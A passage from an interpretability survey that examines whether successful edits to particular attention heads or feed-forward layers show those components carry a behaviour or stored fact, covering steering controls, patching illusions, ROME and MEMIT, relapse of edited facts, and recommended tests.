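Wang and Veitch repeated the truthfulness experiment from *Inference-Time Intervention* on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B with further training. As in the original, they steered the heads with the highest probe accuracy, here 16 of 1,024, and scored the answers on truthfulness and informativeness. They did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads for comparison.

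The selected heads scored much higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. This comparison, which the original experiment lacked, seems to confirm that the selected heads are special.

However, selection and steering rely on the same activations. If a probe can barely separate true from false answers in a head's output, the steering vector for that head may be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because their steering vectors were poor, and better vectors might have worked in the same heads.

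### Training the edit

To test this, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They arranged the training data into 6,560 pairs, each with a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to a question $x$, and trained the edit to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

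Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ is the edited model's. (The paper prints "argmax" before this sum, evidently by mistake.) The two logarithms together measure how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the true answer, and $1/(2\tau)$ is the target for that shift. Wang and Veitch tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which give targets from 5 nats down to 1. A shift of 5 nats multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 150. Overshooting the target also raises the penalty, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further from its original behaviour.

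The edit itself is a rank-one update, which adds a single direction to the layer's output with a strength that varies from token to token. If $S$ is the set of chosen heads in a layer, the residual stream after attention becomes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{32} o_i^h + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{32} a^h\cdot z_i^h\Big)}_{\text{strength}}\;\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{h\in S} b^h W_O^h\Big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

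where $a^h$ and $b^h$ each consist of 128 learned numbers. The vector $b^h$ has the same role as a steering vector. In ordinary steering the strength is constant, whereas here it depends on what the heads are computing for the current token.

As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained rank-one updates to the output projections of all heads, which raised the truthfulness and informativeness scores almost to their maximum. Editing only the 16 selected heads worked about equally well. Editing 16 random heads was often just as effective, even though the same random sets had done badly under simple steering. The successful edit to the selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that those heads carry truthfulness.

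Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, but in the single-head test mentioned earlier, 5 of 24 random heads also matched the benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the 24 heads are representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, though the sample is small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 410. The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head still mattered, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which heads would work.

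The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of prewritten answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it generates. A model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still generate neither. A simpler explanation may be that the probes used to select these heads were also trained on prewritten answers.

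### How local is the edit?

Wang and Veitch restricted the edit by setting $b^h$ to zero for all heads outside $S$, but they didn't restrict $a^h$. The edit therefore reads from all 32 heads in a layer even when it writes through only one, so an edit to a "single head" has 128 numbers for writing and 4,096 for reading.

As a weight edit, it changes the output projection of every head in the layer. If $\delta$ is the direction in the formula above, the new output projection of any head $g$ is

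$$W_O^g + (a^g)^{\top}\delta$$

Only $\delta$ is local to the chosen head, because it has to lie in the 128 dimensions that the head can write to. If another head in the layer responds to questions that invite a misconception, the edit could use that head's output to decide when to act, and the chosen head would supply only a direction.

Setting $a^h$ to zero for all unselected heads would test this. Another option is to edit with a constant strength, which Wang and Veitch mention but didn't use because they wanted the best possible edit at each location. Even if a constant edit worked, it wouldn't show that the head carries information about truthfulness, because the added vector would be the same whatever the head computed.

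### Edits that create a new route

An edit can also work by creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for activation patching along a single direction, which copies only the part of a vector that lies along that direction. Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

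$$h = (x,\;0,\;x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant (zero on every input). Suppose the network runs on the input 1, and a researcher patches in the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on the input 5. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$, as if the input had been 5. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, although neither unit normally contributes to the output.

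Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences about John and Mary. They trained a direction in a feedforward layer so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. The patch reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%, so the layer as a whole doesn't seem to carry this information. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They argue that the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't appear to store it.

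The edits to Alpaca-7B could create new routes even more easily than a patch can, because a patch has to read and write along the same direction, while training a rank-one update sets the two directions separately. The update can therefore connect any signal in the layer to any direction that the chosen heads can write along.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label and regard such effects as real facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for illusions is flawed, because it can reject the direction that carries the signal. In the three-unit network, they split $h_3$ into $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along the second part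 alone produces only 20% of the original effect.

That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. With both remaining vectors rescaled to length 1, both directions keep 100%. The test therefore can't identify the illusory direction in this network. It may be more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

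Wu and colleagues note that patching the feedforward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) suggests that the problem is common. It compared patching along trained directions with patching the whole residual-stream vector at the same place. In six small models, patching along the trained direction changed the output significantly more at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it worked even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, but its effects there were mostly small.

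To a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess effect disappeared.

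They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector alongside that of patching any trained direction. This comparison measures the size of an effect but doesn't show whether the model uses the trained direction. It would miss the problem in the three-unit network, where patching the whole hidden vector also gives an output of 5. The study tested only patching, so its numbers don't carry over to steering or weight edits.

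### Other trained edits

Random heads don't always do as well as selected ones. In *LoFiT* (2024), training vectors to add to selected heads consistently gave better accuracy than doing the same with random heads or a whole layer. These vectors don't depend on the outputs of other heads, which may be one reason random heads did worse here than in Alpaca-7B. In *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), training two random heads per layer also generalised less well than training two selected heads.

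Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, made a closer comparison within layers. The task was to match a marked point in one image to the equivalent point on a different object in another image, with four options. Zhang selected heads through which the second image's tokens attend to the first, then trained only their query and key matrices:

| Heads trained | Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy, InternVL3.5-8B |
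|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| Heads with similar attention between images | 67.9% | 58.0% |
| All heads, similar number of parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

Training the selected heads worked reliably better than training random heads in the same layers, but the random heads still achieved about 90% of the improvement. Because both models use grouped-query attention, training the key matrices also affected some unselected heads. When Zhang trained only the query matrices, the selected heads outperformed the random ones by 3.5 points in Qwen and 4.5 in InternVL.

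To test whether the original models relied on the selected heads, Zhang also spread these heads' attention evenly over the first image. In Qwen, this lowered accuracy at matching points on the same object by 32.2 points, compared with at most 2.4 for control heads. It lowered accuracy at matching equivalent points on different objects by only 2.2 points, yet training the heads improved accuracy on that task by 28 points. The edit therefore succeeded through heads that the original model barely used for the task.

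### Control, normal use and copies

A successful edit at many different heads could suggest that many heads can control the behaviour, that many heads normally carry it, or that heads in the same layer are copies.

Wang and Veitch's experiment supports the conclusion about control, at least for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B and for edits that can read the whole layer. It doesn't show that many heads normally carry truthfulness, because the experiment didn't remove heads or patch in their ordinary outputs. In the earlier example of a layer with two heads, training could make the head that records capital letters write a signal for negation, if its output projection can write in that direction. The edit would then control the model's handling of negation through a head that wasn't previously involved in it.

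The experiment provides even less evidence that heads in the same layer are copies of each other. Each of the five successful heads needed its own trained vector, and five heads drawn at random from 32 layers have about a 73% chance of all being in different layers. The replacement test described earlier would check this more directly.

Wu and colleagues report a case in which several heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small seem to carry the same kind of information. Information about the order of the two names appears mainly in this layer. Patching along a trained direction in any single head never changed the name as intended. Patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. The heads could be supplying complementary parts of the information, but they could also be carrying copies of it, since changing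 one copy would leave the signal from the others in place.

### Which controls does an editing study need?

The most basic control is to make the same kind of edit, with the same amount of tuning, at random heads. How often this succeeds determines how much a successful edit counts as evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{carries}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{doesn't carry}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{carries})}{P(\text{doesn't carry})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{carries})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{doesn't carry})}$$

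Suppose an edit always succeeds at a head that carries the behaviour, and succeeds at 5 in 24 of the other heads. A success then multiplies the odds that the edited head carries the behaviour by 4.8, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 35%. If edits at the other heads always succeed too, a success is no evidence that the edited head carries the behaviour.

As in steering studies, the random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, in the same numbers. One random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-VL-8B in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They used 12 versions of a method for finding heads that attend to relevant parts of an image, and steered each set of 100 heads towards one picture in a grid. They scored each set by how much more probable the right answer became when they steered towards the right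 picture instead of a wrong one.

None of the 12 selected sets scored significantly higher than random sets from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one would have depended heavily on which one was used. These tests used a very high steering strength, and a pilot at a lower strength suggested that several of the selected sets might do better than random ones.

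Stopping the heads from attending to the image gave a much clearer result. It lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 for two of the selected sets, while 250 random sets had almost no effect on average. Steering had barely distinguished one of these two sets from its random counterparts, with a score of 0.148 against their average of 0.147. An editing study therefore also needs to test whether the original model uses the heads. These tests need their own controls, since *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* warns that a researcher may ablate the wrong quantity, or miss an effect because accuracy is already at its minimum.

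Random heads may also need to match the selected ones in other ways. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head from Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing controls with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing controls with similarly large output projections. For trained edits, limiting what the edit can read is just as important. If an edit can write through only one head but read from all 32, its success is weak evidence about that head.

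## What does redundancy mean for changing the facts a model has stored?

A stored fact is hard to change if the model can retrieve it by several routes. The most common editing methods rewrite a few feed-forward layers and leave the attention heads unchanged, so any head that helps produce the old answer can still do so. Experiments on edited models suggest that the new answer usually outweighs the old one without erasing it.

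### Rewriting one feed-forward layer

Locate-and-edit methods find the components that recall a fact and then change their weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the words that name the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored some of the model's internal vectors to their original values. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

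Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the feed-forward layers would add information about Seattle at "Needle", and later attention heads would carry it to "downtown".

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer. It treats this matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The input $k$, or key, identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$, or value, contains what the model recalls about it. (An attention head's keys and values are different vectors.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor takes three steps:

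1. Run the model on several texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the inputs to $W$ at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

If $C$ summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, the third step has an exact solution (with vectors written as columns):

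$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output becomes

$$\hat W k = Wk + \rho(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The number $\rho(k)$ is the share of the edit that applies to a given subject. It is 1 for the Space Needle and ideally close to 0 for other subjects, but it may be larger for similar ones, such as another Seattle landmark.

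ROME works poorly for large numbers of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several feed-forward layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector $z$ that the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers, $L$, at the subject's last token. Layer $l$ then supplies

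$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h^L$ is the stream's current value there. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After the same edits with ROME, one at a time, the figures were 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9%.

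The tracing results are one reason these methods do not edit the heads. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives another. A feed-forward layer's output at a token depends only on that token's vector, whereas a head's output is an average over several tokens, so a feed-forward edit can be both strong and local. The edit still depends on attention, because later heads have to carry "Paris" from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared successful and failed edits and found that attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppress the old one.

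### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

If a fact were stored in one place, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The researchers traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

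The 94.7% is less informative than it seems, because much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the maximum possible increase at every other layer the researchers tested. The last layer is a poor choice because no later attention head can carry a change at the subject to the end of the prompt. The high scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the researchers found similar results with other measures of success, editing methods and models.

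The result makes sense if an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed them. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit can write a strong new answer at any layer whose output later heads read. As with steering, adding a signal through one component is easier than removing it from all the components that supply it.

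*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) found closer agreement between tracing results and editing success in one model but not in another. Both models fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo edited four neighbouring layers at a time with a version of MEMIT and compared editing success with the tracing results for the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits continued to work well in later layers that contributed less to recall.

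This is compatible with the 2023 result because the correlations measure different things. Park and Jo compared averages for groups of layers, while the earlier study tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. Tracing could identify a generally good region and still not help in choosing which layer to edit for a fact about the Space Needle. Park and Jo's neighbouring groups also share three of their four layers, so their correlations rest on fewer independent comparisons than they appear to. Park and Jo themselves chose layers by testing edits directly.

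### Prompts that bring back the old answer

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for cases where an edited model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when other text comes first. In the tests, one of three kinds of text comes before the question: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. AlphaEdit is a later method that changes the weights only in directions not used by the facts the editor wants to preserve.

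| Editing method | New answer to original question | New answer to paraphrases | Old answer after summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 95–99% | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 94–100% | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 84–92% | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These figures overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases where at least one of three editing methods had already produced a relapse. But the figures do show that an edit can pass the usual tests and still fail on a prompt of this kind.

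Attention in later layers seems to be partly responsible for the old answer's high probability after editing. Xie and colleagues converted each head's output into next-token probabilities, then zeroed the heads that gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The largest improvement was in Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT, where the old answer fell from 57.5% to 32.4% and the new one rose from 12.2% to 26.1%. But in all six combinations of model and method, the old answer remained more probable than the new one on average, so other components evidently favour it too.

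It isn't clear that these heads retrieve a stored fact. The added text generally names the old answer, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt, as induction heads do. The other half of the explanation doesn't require stored knowledge either. In earlier layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer never became stronger than the new one there.

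### Suppressing a fact without erasing it

In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues give stronger evidence that the old fact survives. They tested whether deleting the same weights could undo many different edits. They edited 3,000 facts separately with ROME, which gave 3,000 versions of one feed-forward matrix. They then trained a single mask, which sets the same entries to zero in every version, to make the old answer more probable than the new one. The mask also had to keep most of the weights and leave the model's other predictions close to the original.

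In GPT-2 XL, deleting 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 82% of 1,700 edits that the researchers hadn't used in training. In 77% of cases the model's top prediction matched that of the original model, so the mask usually did more than tip the balance between two answers. The results were similar in other models and for MEMIT:

| Model | ROME edits reversed | MEMIT edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
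| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

The new edits and the training edits involved the same ten relations, such as where something is located, so the mask might work less well for other kinds of fact.

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work through "overattention", in which the edited layer produces a signal so strong that later attention layers pick it up at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the answer's score for edited facts, compared with 0.13 for original ones. Contributions from later attention layers also rose sharply, while those from later feed-forward layers were broadly similar for old and new facts. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution.

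When they applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of edits still succeeded without them, and any method would probably struggle after losing the weights that earlier edits had relied on most.

ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other route to the fact unchanged, so it's unsurprising that some of the old fact remains. The mask experiment adds evidence that the remaining parts of the model can still produce the old answer in most cases. They may do so through the rest of the edited layer, other feed-forward layers, attention heads or self-repair. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these, and it doesn't show that heads in one layer hold copies of the fact.

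### Why a stronger edit isn't enough

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the old answer's score receives 2 points from the edited layer and 3 from other routes. An edit replaces the layer's 2 points with 6 for the new answer, which then wins 6 to 3. But some prompts strengthen the other routes by 4 points, and on those the old answer wins 7 to 6. The edit also affects related subjects. If one has the same true answer, with the same scores, and $\rho = 0.6$, the edit takes $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points from its true answer and gives $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$ to the false one.

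| Situation | Edit worth 6 points: old and new answer | Edit worth 8 points: old and new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 3 and 6 | 3 and 8 |
| Prompt that favours the old answer | 7 and 6 | 7 and 8 |
| Related subject, where the old answer is still true | 3.8 and 3.6 | 3.8 and 4.8 |

The weaker edit fails on the second row, and the stronger one fails on the third. If the editor could remove the 3 points that the other routes supply for this subject, the weaker edit would pass all three tests, because the old answer would score only 4 even on the prompt that favours it. The editor would first have to find those routes, some of which may run through attention heads.

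### Editing the components that use a fact

An edited model may also fail to use a new fact in reasoning. Someone who changes the model's stored fact about who a country's prime minister is would want its answer to "Which party does the prime minister lead?" to change too. Zhao, He and colleagues tried to solve this in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (April 2026) by editing every component involved in such a chain of reasoning.

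The MCircKE method runs the model on a multi-step prompt and on a matching prompt about a different subject. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between the two runs, and keeps the few thousand most important connections. It then trains small changes to the weight matrices involved in those connections, including the query, key, value and output matrices of individual heads, and leaves all other weights fixed.

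In GPT-2 Large, the researchers examined a question that requires linking the video game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and then Crytek to "English". Only a few heads per layer contributed to the answer in this single example. They also patched individual components in 100 two-step questions. Some heads mainly helped to recover the intermediate answer (such as Crytek), others the final one, and many contributed to both. The heads that favoured the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers.

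The table gives accuracy on edited facts. CaKE, the strongest earlier method, trains the model on extra multi-step examples of the new fact.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, direct questions | GPT-2 Large, multi-step | GPT-J, direct questions | GPT-J, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| MEMIT | 35.0% | 7.8% | not reported | not reported |
| CaKE | 71.7% | 35.0% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
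| MCircKE | 64.9% | 50.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

MCircKE far outperformed ROME and MEMIT on multi-step questions, but part of this advantage may come from how it finds components. It builds its prompts by joining the facts in a chain, so the prompts contain information about the kind of reasoning the test requires, while ROME and MEMIT receive only the fact to change. An edit tuned to one chain might help less with another.

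Zhao and colleagues also varied which parts they trained, using 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large. Training only the feed-forward layers gave 58.9% accuracy on direct questions and 26.0% on multi-step ones. Training everything gave 61.4% and 39.3%, and training the selected components gave 73.2% and 67.7%. Attention therefore seems to matter for using a new fact in multi-step questions, even if feed-forward layers are enough for recalling it.

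Training an equal number of random connections gave only 15.1% on multi-step questions. These connections came from the whole model, so the result doesn't show that other heads in the same layers would have failed.

### Writing a new association into a head

In September 2026, Oskin edited heads directly in a model with the same twelve-layer design as GPT-2 Small, aiming to install arbitrary associations of the form "after A, say B". Each edit rewrote a single unit, either a neuron in a feed-forward layer or one dimension of a head's value vector. An edit succeeded if B became one of the ten most likely tokens after A, B didn't become more likely elsewhere, and the model's loss rose by less than 10%.

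By this standard, 32% of feed-forward edits succeeded, compared with only 10% of attention edits. Editing a feed-forward neuron could move B from rank 578 to rank 1 while raising the loss from 3.173 to 3.181. Editing a head took about eight times the strength to move B to rank 1, which raised the loss to 3.501. The new signal was weaker in a head because attention averaged it with values from other tokens.

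Some heads are better places than others to write a new association, even if several could lose their present function without much harm. Oskin gave every head the same new value weights and measured the correlation between what each head collected and the current token, which ranged from −0.02 to 0.75. Installing the association succeeded in 1% of trials when it used the least active dimension in a layer, and in 8% when it used the head that picked up the signal from A most sharply.

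Editing the query and key as well worked better, because it made the head attend to the right token. The edit strength had to be tuned to each head, since the size of attention scores varies by orders of magnitude between heads. These results come from one small model and from adding new associations, where there was no existing fact to override.

### Edits to heads that share keys and values

Oskin's model gives each head its own keys and values. In a model with grouped-query attention, an edit to one head's keys or values also reaches the other heads in its group. Suppose an editor changes $W_V$ so that the value of token $j$ shifts by $\delta$. The attention patterns in that layer stay the same, and the group's contribution at token $i$ changes by

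$$\sum_{h \in \text{group}} a_{ij}^h\, \delta\, W_O^h$$

Every query head that attends to token $j$ passes on the change $\delta$ through its own output projection $W_O^h$. An editor generally can't choose $\delta$ to affect only one of these heads. Unless $W_O^h$ maps some nonzero vectors to zero, $\delta\, W_O^h$ is zero only when $\delta$ is zero, so a head is unaffected by the edit only if it doesn't attend to the token.

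Keys allow slightly more control. If token $j$'s key shifts by $\varepsilon$, head $h$'s score for that token changes by $q_i^h \cdot \varepsilon / \sqrt{d_h}$. With four query heads and 128 dimensions, the editor can usually find an $\varepsilon$ for a given prompt that is perpendicular to three of the queries but not to the fourth, so only one head's attention changes. The queries are different on another prompt, and the same edit may affect all four heads.

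An edit to a head's output projection avoids this problem. *Keel* (2026) describes one that a frontier model made to a small Qwen3.5 model, which often got stuck in repetitive reasoning. Multiplying one head's output weights by 1.5 raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and halving them lowered it by the same amount. Strengthening the neighbouring head by the same factor also lowered accuracy. The edit changed a behaviour, not a stored fact, but the results show that the same change to two heads in one layer can have opposite effects.

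Sharing keys and values can also be useful if several heads in a group supply the old answer. The heads that Xie and colleagues examined in Llama 3 8B include heads 6 and 7 of the last layer. They isolated the directions in each head's output that most favoured the old answer. For both heads, those directions alone placed the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 63% of cases. Llama 3 8B groups its query heads in consecutive fours, so these two share keys and values with two other heads, and one value edit would affect all four. The old answer can often be read from either head 6 or head 7, but the researchers silenced the prominent heads together, so it's unknown whether either could replace the other.

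### Tests for an edited fact

If a model has several routes to a fact, an editor needs questions that are likely to use different ones. For an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, these could be:

| Test | Example | Correct result after the edit | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Visitors to the Space Needle arrive in the city of" | Paris | The edit depends on the original wording |
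| Multi-step question | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" | France | Later components don't use the new fact |
| Prompt that invites the old answer | "Seattle. Seattle. The Space Needle is in" | Paris | Another route still supplies the old answer, or the model is copying it |
| Unrelated fact | "Pike Place Market is in" | Seattle | The edit has spread to other subjects |

The first and last tests are standard, and Meng and colleagues use both. They also check that the edited model writes fluently. But paraphrases usually keep the subject's name, so they may produce nearly the same key at the edited layer and follow the same route through the model as the original question. That could explain why ROME passed at least 95% of paraphrase tests in Llama while the old answer returned in 38% to 62% of the selected cases.

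The other tests need controls. Before attributing a wrong multi-step answer to the edit, an editor should check that the model can recall that Paris is in France and could answer the question about the original city. The prompt that invites the old answer can be compared with one that repeats a city that was never the answer, such as Chicago. If the model outputs "Chicago" after this prompt as often as it output "Seattle" after the first, it is probably copying from the prompt. If it outputs "Seattle" much more often, the old fact is more likely to have survived. The unrelated facts should include similar subjects with the same original answer, because $\rho$ is likely to be largest for them.

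Separate averages for the four tests can hide failures. If each test has a pass rate of 90%, the share of edits that pass all four could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how often the same edits fail more than one test. A study should therefore also report how many edits pass every test.
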